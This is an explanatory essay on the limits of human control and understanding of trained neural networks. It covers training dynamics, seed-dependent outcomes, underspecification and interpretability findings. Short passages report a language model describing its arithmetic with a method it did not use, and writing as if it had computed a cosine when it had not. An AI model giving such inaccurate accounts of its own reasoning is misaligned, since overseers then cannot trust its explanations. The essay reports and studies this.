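# Limits on human control and comprehension of neural-network solutions before they are completed

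## What people specify and what training decides

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers use such networks to recognise faces, transcribe speech, write software and prove theorems. Instead of setting the numbers by hand, people state what they want, supply examples and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the numbers until the network performs well enough to use. Training often works on problems for which nobody could have written a program by hand. But the people who start a training run usually cannot choose the specific form of the resulting network, and often they cannot understand it before it exists or for some time afterwards. This limit affects engineers trying to predict how a system will behave, as well as courts and regulators who must decide who should have known when something has gone wrong.

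In ordinary programming, by contrast, programmers write the rules themselves. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an internet shop. When a customer clicks to add an item to the shopping cart, the program adds an entry to a table that links the customer's ID to the product's. Programmers write that rule, work through awkward cases such as a customer trying to pay for an empty cart, and can for the most part launch the shop with confidence before a real customer has visited it. Matthias (2004) wrote in *The responsibility gap* that in this kind of programming, the programmer controls the machine's behaviour in every detail and can repair an error by changing particular statements.

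The textbook's next example is a program that listens for a wake word such as "Alexa". A microphone delivers roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and nobody knows a rule that reliably turns those measurements into a yes or a no. People can recognize the word, though, so they can label recordings. The programmers therefore write a program whose behaviour depends on many settings, and a second program that uses the labelled recordings to find good values for those settings.

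The makers of a neural network specify its goal, the data, its general shape and the test it has to pass. Training then produces a procedure that they did not write.

### The parts of a specification

A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In the oldest version, the perceptron, the activation function returns 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) shows how to choose a perceptron's weights and bias by hand. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1.5, the perceptron returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Changing the bias to −0.5 makes it compute "or". No single perceptron can compute "one or the other but not both", because it can only divide the possible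 inputs with a straight line. Three perceptrons can do it if one computes "not both", another computes "or", and the last joins their outputs with "and".

That small network has nine adjustable numbers, and the person who chose them can say what each one is for. So a neural network need not be hard to understand. Hanada notes that people could, in principle, build any logic circuit this way. But they do not know which circuit would recognise a face or a wake word, so they let training set the numbers.

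People fix the architecture, which consists of how many neurons there are, how they connect and which activation function they use. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it as a set of possible functions, all with the same structure and different weights. Training picks one of these functions by adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, on a set of examples called the training data. The makers hold back other examples as a test set, since a network can do well on its training data by memorising them and still fail on new examples. They accept the network if it does well on the test set, and otherwise change the settings and train again. Hanada warns that a common mistake is to pick the best of several networks by their test scores, which fits the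 choice to the test set. Choosing between networks requires a third set of examples.

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. The specification includes a seed, the number that fixes these random choices. People can pick the seed, but they have no reason to expect one seed to suit their purpose better than another.

The usual training method is gradient descent. The gradient tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. The method moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

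w(new) = w − ε × gradient

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take the smallest possible network, f(x) = wx, with a single weight and a single training example, x = 2 with the correct output 6. The squared loss is (6 − 2w)², and its gradient is 8w − 24. If the weight starts at w = 1, the network outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With ε = 0.1 the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The network now outputs 5.2, and the loss has dropped to 0.64. Another step gives 2.92, and further steps bring the weight as close to 3 as anyone likes. (Some textbooks, Hanada among them, put a factor of ½ in front of the squared loss. The first gradient would then be −8 and the first step half as long.)

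In this example, anyone can find the solution without running the training, because 3 × 2 = 6. People can't do this for large networks, which have up to trillions of weights, because the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others.

The update rule also doesn't specify a method. The loss measures how wrong the output was, and any change to the weights that reduces this error is acceptable. Hanada points out that if a collection of cat and dog photographs includes several huskies standing in snow, a network can lower its loss by learning that snow means dog. Nobody asked for that, but the specification does not exclude it. This common problem, in which several procedures meet a specification equally well but behave differently on other inputs, is called underspecification.

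Developers sometimes leave the method open on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from rewards instead of from correct outputs. The developers rewarded the model for correct final results and for writing its reasoning between set markers. They did not constrain the content of that reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. During training, the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

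### Two meanings of "solution"

People use the word "solution" for two different things. A learned solution is the procedure that a network's weights encode after training. An answer is one output of the trained network, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a plan.

Addition shows the difference between an answer and the learned solution that produces it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model's answer, 95, is easy to check. To see how the model reached it, the researchers looked inside and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum while the other worked out its last digit exactly. This was neither of the obvious possibilities they had considered, a memorised table of sums and the longhand method taught in schools. Yet when asked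 how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, so a person who relied on that description would have had the correct answer but misunderstood how the model got it.

### Control and comprehension

The remark that a network's makers "did not know what they were building" may be about control, the ability to choose the form of a solution, or about comprehension, knowing what the solution is and why it works. The person who wrote the shop program has both. With trained networks, people can have one without the other. For example, Anthropic's researchers now understand a good deal about an addition procedure that nobody chose.

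DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the text hard to read. When training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the desired language. The reward slightly reduced performance. It gave the developers some control over the form of the text, but they could not learn from it how the model solves a problem.

The philosopher Lenhard's idea of pragmatic understanding, which Stein and Raidl adopt, ties understanding more closely to control. A researcher has it if she can recognise the characteristic consequences of a set-up without calculating them exactly, and can intervene to get the behaviour she wants. By that standard, a designer who could reliably steer training would count as understanding it, even if she couldn't explain why her methods worked. The standard is fairly modest, but Stein and Raidl argue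 that researchers often fail to meet it when they choose how to set the starting weights.

### What "before it is completed" means

A solution can be incomplete at several points, and people can know different things at each.

Before training, only the specification exists, so people have to forecast the learned solution from the design and from earlier runs. According to Stein and Raidl, it is typically very hard to anticipate, even qualitatively, how a given way of drawing the starting weights will affect training, and designers often resort to guesswork.

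Engineers can stop training at any step, read every weight and test the partly trained network. DeepSeek's developers followed DeepSeek-R1-Zero through 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reviewed its work. Some changes had a known cause. Accuracy and length both jumped at about step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length. They noticed the other changes as they happened. Developers can tell from such measurements that a model's way of working is changing, but not what it will change into.

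When training ends, the weights stop changing and the learned solution is complete, but the network has not yet computed answers for new inputs. A hospital may know precisely how often a diagnostic network is right and still not know what it will output for the next patient until someone runs it.

The last point at which people can examine a solution before it is complete is while the network is producing it. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and many models first write out intermediate reasoning that people can read as it appears. This text helps, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reaches its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote as if it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model.

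People can also examine a model's internals to learn part of its answer, and change it, before the model writes it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, although they had expected it to pick the rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. At the time, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed some hours to analyse a few dozen words of input.

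### Readable rules and spread-out weights

Older artificial intelligence was easier to control. An expert system stores what it knows as explicit rules, such as rules for diagnosing motor faults, and an engineer can read the rules and correct any that are wrong. Matthias concedes that this control is incomplete, because the programmer may not know the order in which the system searches its rules, but he thinks this matters little as long as the rules are readable. A neural network, on his account, contains no list of what it has learned. Its designer chooses the architecture and the meaning of the inputs and outputs, but has to infer everything else by trying out test cases.

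Going back to readable rules is seldom an option. A rule-based system for recognising speech or images would need an unmanageable number of rules, according to *AI in Neuromedicine*, an overview from the German bioethics centre DRZE. These are the tasks for which doctors and others most want neural networks.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of information spread across a network. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. No single neuron represents cats, and an engineer who deleted neuron 1 to remove cats would also remove chairs.

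Matthias concluded that nobody can look at the information stored in a network, and DRZE still holds that even the designers cannot predict or understand exactly how one works. Taken literally, the first claim is now too strong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour of a language model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and he now estimated from a random sample of 500 that about 70% had a single main meaning. For a more recent model the estimate was roughly 90%, although the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See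 Everything*, cautioned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the more basic difficulty that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it, and that neurons with innocent meanings could do something quite different in combination. Nobody yet has the assurance about a network that an engineer gets from reading an expert system's rules and knowing that there are no others.

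### Learning opacity and prediction opacity

Stein and Raidl call this failure to understand why a trained network gives the answers it gives "prediction opacity". They distinguish it from "learning opacity", a failure to understand how training arrives at its result. Learning opacity can persist even when researchers have full access to the training process.

Stein and Raidl call training opaque because of where the procedure leads when a computer repeats it over a very large number of steps. They grant that someone with the algorithm, the settings, the data and the code has a complete representation of what happens in training, but researchers with all of this still meet behaviour that they did not expect and struggle to explain. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, locates the opacity only in trained networks, because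 the training procedure is public and simple enough for first-year students of the subject to program themselves. This description of the procedure is correct, and Stein and Raidl do not dispute it.

A trained network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the weights can write down the whole formula. But according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the formula generally can't be interpreted in terms of the phenomenon it models. Secrecy can add to this opacity, but publishing everything would not remove it.

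Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would help to explain trained networks, which is plausible because training produces those networks. It is less clear that explaining a trained network helps to explain its training. Anthropic's researchers traced how their model adds two numbers, but they could only conjecture about why training produced that method. They suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such help.

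## Why the course of training is hard to foresee

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to the nature of training, which they describe as a dynamical system, a set of possible states with a rule that turns each state into the next. The state is the network's current weights, the rule is the gradient descent update, and the training data are the system's surroundings. Scientists also describe the weather and animal populations as dynamical systems, and often cannot forecast them. Stein and Raidl find the same obstacles in training: small changes at the start can have large effects, the parts of the system influence one another, and the surroundings affect the outcome.

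### Small differences at the start

The logistic map is a formula that biologists use to model how the size of a population in one generation affects its size in the next:

x(next) = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population size on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the growth rate. Stein and Raidl set r to 4 and compare starting values of 0.51 and 0.52.

| Step | Starting at 0.51 | Starting at 0.52 |
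|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

After one step, the two populations are closer together than at the start. After ten, one is at about half its maximum and the other is almost at its maximum. A biologist who miscounted the first generation by one percentage point could not usefully forecast the tenth.

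The one-weight network f(x) = wx, the earlier example of gradient descent, reaches the same result from any starting value, because with a learning rate of 0.1 each step takes the weight four fifths of the remaining way to 3. With a second weight, the result can depend on the starting values. In the network f(x) = uvx, with the same training example (x = 2, correct output 6), any two weights whose product is 3 bring the loss to zero. If both weights start at 0.1 and the steps are small, both rise to about 1.73. If both start at −0.1, both fall to about −1.73. The two finished networks compute the same function, so different weights need not mean different behaviour.

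Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns the strategy for setting the starting weights, meaning the probability distribution from which a computer draws them. They think this matters more than the exact values. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that, with one common activation function, the choice of strategy could change the error on test data by up to 12%. Some strategies put many neurons in a range where their output hardly responds to their input, so their weights barely change during training. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a network could learn a task with one strategy and fail with another, although the two distributions differed in only one parameter.

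The exact values of a network's weights matter too, at least for a short time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image-recognition network, made a tiny change to one copy and trained both on the same pictures in the same order. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in loss along this line means the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions, and changing one weight at the start was enough to cause such a rise. The rise remained when the researchers reordered the neurons to check whether the networks differed only in neuron order. The networks' internal representations differed as well, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

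The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training than at the start, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. Wider, shallower networks and a slower build-up of the learning rate made the start of training more stable, but not fully stable. The copies performed about equally well, so an engineer who cares only about the average score could ignore the difference between them.

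Whether training is chaotic in the mathematical sense seems to depend on the network and its settings. Chaos usually means that small differences grow exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) gives a toy model in which gradient descent is strictly chaotic if the learning rate is large enough. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a transition to chaos in small networks over a range of learning rates. Stein and Raidl's argument does not require chaos, only that small changes at the start can lead to significantly different behaviour.

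### Every weight depends on the others

In the network f(x) = uvx, the gradient for u is −4v(6 − 2uv), so u's next step depends on v. With u at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises u by about 0.02 if v is 0.1, and by about 0.45 if v is 2. The new value of u then changes v's next step. In a large network, each weight can affect the next step of every other weight in this way.

Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to that between predators and prey. The number of prey limits how many hunts succeed, and successful hunts reduce the number of prey. When a process keeps changing the conditions that constrain it, mathematicians often cannot find a formula that gives its state after any number of steps, and have to compute the steps one by one.

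Feedback can also produce behaviour that nobody expected. In the one-weight network, a learning rate above 0.25 makes the weight overshoot 3 by more each time. This limit is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, and the curvature here is 8. Traditional theory therefore suggested that networks train successfully because the curvature stays below 2 divided by the learning rate. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), however, the curvature typically rises until it reaches that value. The weights then begin to swing back and forth, and the loss goes up. The swings carry the network to a region of lower curvature, where they die down. This cycle repeats, while the loss falls over the long run.

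### The data and their order

A network can learn from data only if the data affect its training, but people often cannot predict how a given change in the data will affect the result.

The order of the training examples affects what a network learns, as does their content. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and later switching to more varied shapes. How well the network did on new shapes depended on whether they used the easy cases and when they switched. Hacohen and Weinshall later found that the order also affects how fast a network learns.

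Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that nobody could have found the change by looking through the training images. The alteration changed how the trained network classified 16 out of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed it to do this, so most small changes probably matter much less.

### What engineers can do and weather forecasters cannot

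Engineers have full access to the training rule, the starting weights and the data, which sets training apart from natural systems such as the weather. Meteorologists never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so when a forecast fails, they may be unable to tell whether their model was wrong or their measurements were too coarse. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, conclude that the obstacle to a theory of training is complexity, not opacity. Stein and Raidl accept the same facts but use "opacity" for the lack of understanding that complexity causes, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about what the word means.

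Full access lets engineers repeat a run, apart from small differences that hardware and rounding can introduce. But to learn the weights of a realistic network after 10,000 steps, they still have to compute the 9,999 steps before. Researchers therefore study training largely by running it many times and generalising from the results. Stein and Raidl point out that researchers often design these experiments to favour the result they hope for, measure little except performance and leave key concepts vague, and that some findings have not held up when others repeated the work.

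Sensitivity to the start does not by itself rule out a shortcut. The logistic map with r = 4 has one:

x(n) = sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ = x(0)

Anyone who knows the starting value precisely enough can calculate the thousandth generation directly. Some very simple networks have similar shortcuts. Simon and colleagues list deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, among the solvable cases. The smallest is f(x) = uvx. If the steps are small, u² − v² stays almost constant during training, so the starting weights are enough to work out the final ones. Nobody has a comparable formula for the networks people use in practice.

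### Skills that appear by chance

Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Few laboratories can afford this with large models, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten per size with the original run. The models have between 14 million and 410 million weights, and each run lasts 143,000 steps.

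*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses runs of these five sizes to study when particular skills appear. In one test, the model reads a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply that item. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, although others of the same size did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it. Among the models that learned the skill, the training step at which it appeared varied widely from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, including one that involves working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

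The probability a model gave the correct item jumped from very low to high between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 steps later. The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words the model draws on as it predicts the next one. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version with the skill into the version without it restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier version had lacked little except the right patterns. In artificial tasks where the correct pattern was known, nudging the heads toward it made learning almost immediate.

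These results concern elementary skills, and the main test used a single example of each. Models can learn to solve different examples of the same task at different times. When the researchers tried several copying sequences on the ten largest models, only seven copied all of them correctly. A sharp jump on one copying example therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can copy in general.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not.

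This bears on a dispute over emergent capabilities, abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some researchers think a model needs a certain size to acquire such an ability. Others think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. Zhao and colleagues found the two clusters even when they used a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone does not explain them. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, but above that minimum size the share of successful runs rose gradually. Researchers who train one model at each size would see a sudden jump at whatever size their seed happened to succeed.

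The same thing happened with a larger language model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, by replacing its last layers with different random ones. They then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the versions split into a group that failed and a group that did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large had no failing group at 10%. Because most of the model was the same in every version, the variation between complete training runs could be larger or smaller.

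The 80 versions split into two groups, but their overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so an engineer who watched only the loss could not tell which kind of model was developing. Chance seems to matter most for skills that a model is only just large enough to learn, or that its training data barely cover. If this holds for bigger models, the newest abilities of each generation will be the hardest to predict.

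### What stays the same from run to run

Much of training does not depend on the seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model (3 million weights) from four seeds. They measured how strongly each attention head supported or opposed different continuations of a text, and for each seed drew a map that placed continuations with similar measurements close together. Word endings, repeated phrases and runs of blank spaces took up similar positions in all four maps, and the overall layout developed in a similar way.

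Models trained with different random seeds relied mainly on different heads to continue repeated phrases. These were numbers 6 and 7 of the second layer with one seed, number 0 with another, and numbers 1 and 3 with a third. Some stages of development also differed, as a group of blank spaces broke away from the rest of the map during training with only two of the four seeds. An engineer who had studied one of these models could expect the next to contain heads for repeated phrases, but would not know which heads they would be.

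Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and went through the later phases of training at similar times. Models of the same size that differed only in their random seed usually reached similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

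In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, the loss rose suddenly and performance dropped. Statistics of their weights had departed from the normal pattern long before the scores got worse, so such statistics might be useful as an early warning. But to forecast a run's final performance reliably, the researchers needed data from at least the first 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, by which point a developer would have paid for more than four fifths of the training.

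Networks of quite different designs also show regularities in training. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares the predictions of image classifiers at successive stages of training. The networks differed in architecture, size, training method and starting weights. Their predictions could have varied in millions of ways, but they all stayed close to one surface with few dimensions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models, which can be solved exactly, to argue that this common path comes from the task and not the networks. This is consistent with the results of Kwok and colleagues, since two networks' weights can drift far apart while their predictions improve in much the same way.

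### Whether some of the opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. Sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback and dependence on the data are fundamental to how networks learn, and removing them would result in a different kind of learning. They suspect that attempts to reduce opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless people build interpretable learning methods from the outset.

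The premise is convincing, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because people can come to understand a process better without changing it. Mathematicians understand the logistic map well, for example, but it is still just as sensitive to initial conditions.

Cohen and colleagues have done something similar for training. They derived an equation for the average path of the weights, which they call a central flow, instead of following each swing. It accurately predicted the smoothed loss of several practical types of network over long stretches of training, and it let the researchers explain how training makes progress despite the swings. Stein and Raidl rightly cite this work as evidence that the detailed path is hard to analyse. But their definition of learning opacity also covers coarser matters, such as the speed of training, and Cohen and colleagues have reduced the opacity of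 those.

Their result applies only to training that uses all the data at every step, whereas engineers normally use small random batches. The researchers also have to simulate the average path on a computer, so their result helps explain training but doesn't provide a faster way to predict its course. They don't explain why the curvature rises.

Simon and colleagues expect more progress of this kind. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a theory of training could predict overall quantities without following each weight. They admit that current understanding is primitive and that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. Stein and Raidl name the search for the right level of detail as a promising route, so the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest.

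How well people can foresee the course of training therefore depends on what they want to know. They can already use scaling laws to forecast a large model's overall loss from smaller models. They have no shortcut for predicting the exact path of every weight, though nobody has proved that none exists, and few people need to know that path. Harder questions lie between these two, such as whether a particular run will produce a model that can do a particular thing. Researchers can estimate the odds if they can do enough runs, but Zhao and colleagues needed at least 80 per setting, which is not feasible for the largest models.

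Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for a science that extends the success in predicting loss to capabilities, biases and safety. They also note that researchers who average over seeds are treating the differences between seeds as noise, often without saying so. That may be right for a general theory of training, but a hospital buys one network from one run, and whatever that network happened to learn affects its patients.

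## Why the same data and the same score allow different solutions

Training runs that differ only by chance can produce networks that score alike and behave differently. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the two inputs are equal in all the training data, and the correct output is three times either one. The inputs might be readings from two sensors on the same machine. On this data the model outputs (w₁ + w₂) × x₁, so any two weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly, such as 1.5 and 1.5, 3 and 0, or 103 and −100.

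The starting weights determine which pair gradient descent finds. For the training example (1, 1), with correct output 3, the squared loss is (3 − w₁ − w₂)². Its derivative with respect to each weight is −2(3 − w₁ − w₂), so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. If both start at 0, a learning rate of 0.1 takes them to 0.6, then to 0.96, and eventually to 1.5. If they start at 2 and 0, each rises by 0.5, and they end at 2.5 and 0.5.

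| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 |

The two finished models agree whenever the inputs are equal, so they get the same score on any test set from the same source as the training data. They disagree when the second sensor fails and reads 0. A single example with unequal inputs would determine the weights, which no amount of data with equal inputs can do. For instance, if the correct output for (1, 0) is 2, the weights have to be 2 and 1, and both models are wrong.

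When gradient descent starts from zero, it finds the pair of weights that fits the data and has the smallest sum of squares, here 4.5 compared with 6.5 for the other pair. This determines which solution is learned when the data allow more than one, but it is unrelated to what the machine's owner wants when a sensor breaks.

### Underspecification and flawed data

The two-weight model is a simple case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares underspecified problems to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. A network with more weights than training examples is underspecified in this way from the start.

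In an underspecified problem, a network without a given fault could score just as well as one with it, but nothing in the specification favors the network without the fault. A flaw in the data is different, because the fault itself raises the score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and a network can improve its score on the photographs by relying on the ink. Every network that does as well as possible on that test will therefore rely on the ink.

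The consequences can be serious even when the form of the model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model in which β is how fast a disease spreads and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only this rate. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. But infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 12% in the second. In the researchers' simulation, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

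### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed the same effect in a language model. They further trained 100 copies of Google's BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

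The next test used sentences that expose a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses only words from it. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On examples with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, so even the best run was not much better than guessing, which would have given 50%. Such sentences are rare in the training data, so a model could rely on the shortcut and lose almost no accuracy on the standard test. BERT is far smaller than current language models, and these results are old, but the experiment showed how little a standard score can reveal about the solution a model has learned.

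*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data? (2025)* describes small models whose training examples fit two rules. The first is that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second is that the brackets are also properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. On such strings, a model that learned the second rule scores 100%, and one that learned the first scores 0%.

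D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in systems close to practical use. They trained each system repeatedly with different random choices, confirmed that the scores on the standard test were nearly equal, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

| Networks | Standard test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
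| 30 larger image classifiers | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 versions of BERT that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 versions of BERT that work out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

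For the third row, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did this for many occupations and compared the ratings with American employment statistics. In some versions of the model the ratings followed the statistics closely, and in others much less so, although the versions had nearly the same standard scores.

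For the image classifiers, the standard score barely predicted how well a network would handle damaged pictures. The researchers also proved that, for any one network of a simplified type, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but leaves an equally accurate network with different random weights almost unaffected. So a weakness can be specific to one training run, and testing networks from other runs will not reveal it.

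The medical results are similar but less decisive. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the unfamiliar one. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions varied more on one of the darker skin types than sampling noise would easily explain. But the researchers examined four skin types, found convincing extra variation in only one, and called the result exploratory.

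Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks to classify small photographs, and some seeds gave test scores more than a percentage point higher than others. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage had been almost entirely luck with the test images. The seed hardly affected accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, but it did matter under distribution shift, when the inputs a network receives in use differ from those it was trained and tested on. We would expect this from the two-weight model, in which the training data fix the sum of the weights but not their difference.

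Equally accurate networks can disagree about individual cases, as the Pythia models did. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and success on one was practically unrelated to success on the other. The seed can therefore change an individual loan decision or diagnosis without changing average accuracy.

Statisticians call a group of equally accurate models a "Rashomon set" and use "predictive multiplicity" for conflicts among their predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents methods that reduced these conflicts by correcting biases around individual cases and reconciling pairs of models that disagreed, while keeping accuracy competitive. The methods need several models to compare, so a buyer with only one cannot use them to find out whether others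 would have disagreed.

### Evidence from newer language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* notes that cost makes comparisons across several seeds rare, even for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

*Physics of Language Models (2025)* reports eight full training runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between runs, and substantial variation remained when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable. As in the earlier examples, the runs differed less on the quantity that training directly optimizes than on other measures, although Jordan's results suggest that part of the benchmark variation may be noise from small tests.

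Fine-tuning can also produce different solutions from the same data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* compares three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek and differed only in their seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. But they failed to give their answers in the requested form 3%, 10% and 41% of the time. The model with the 41% failure rate also did much worse on logic questions, so in this case a broad enough test would have caught the problem.

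Larger model size may remove some of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models became more alike and then sharply less so. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Their predictions were more similar for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

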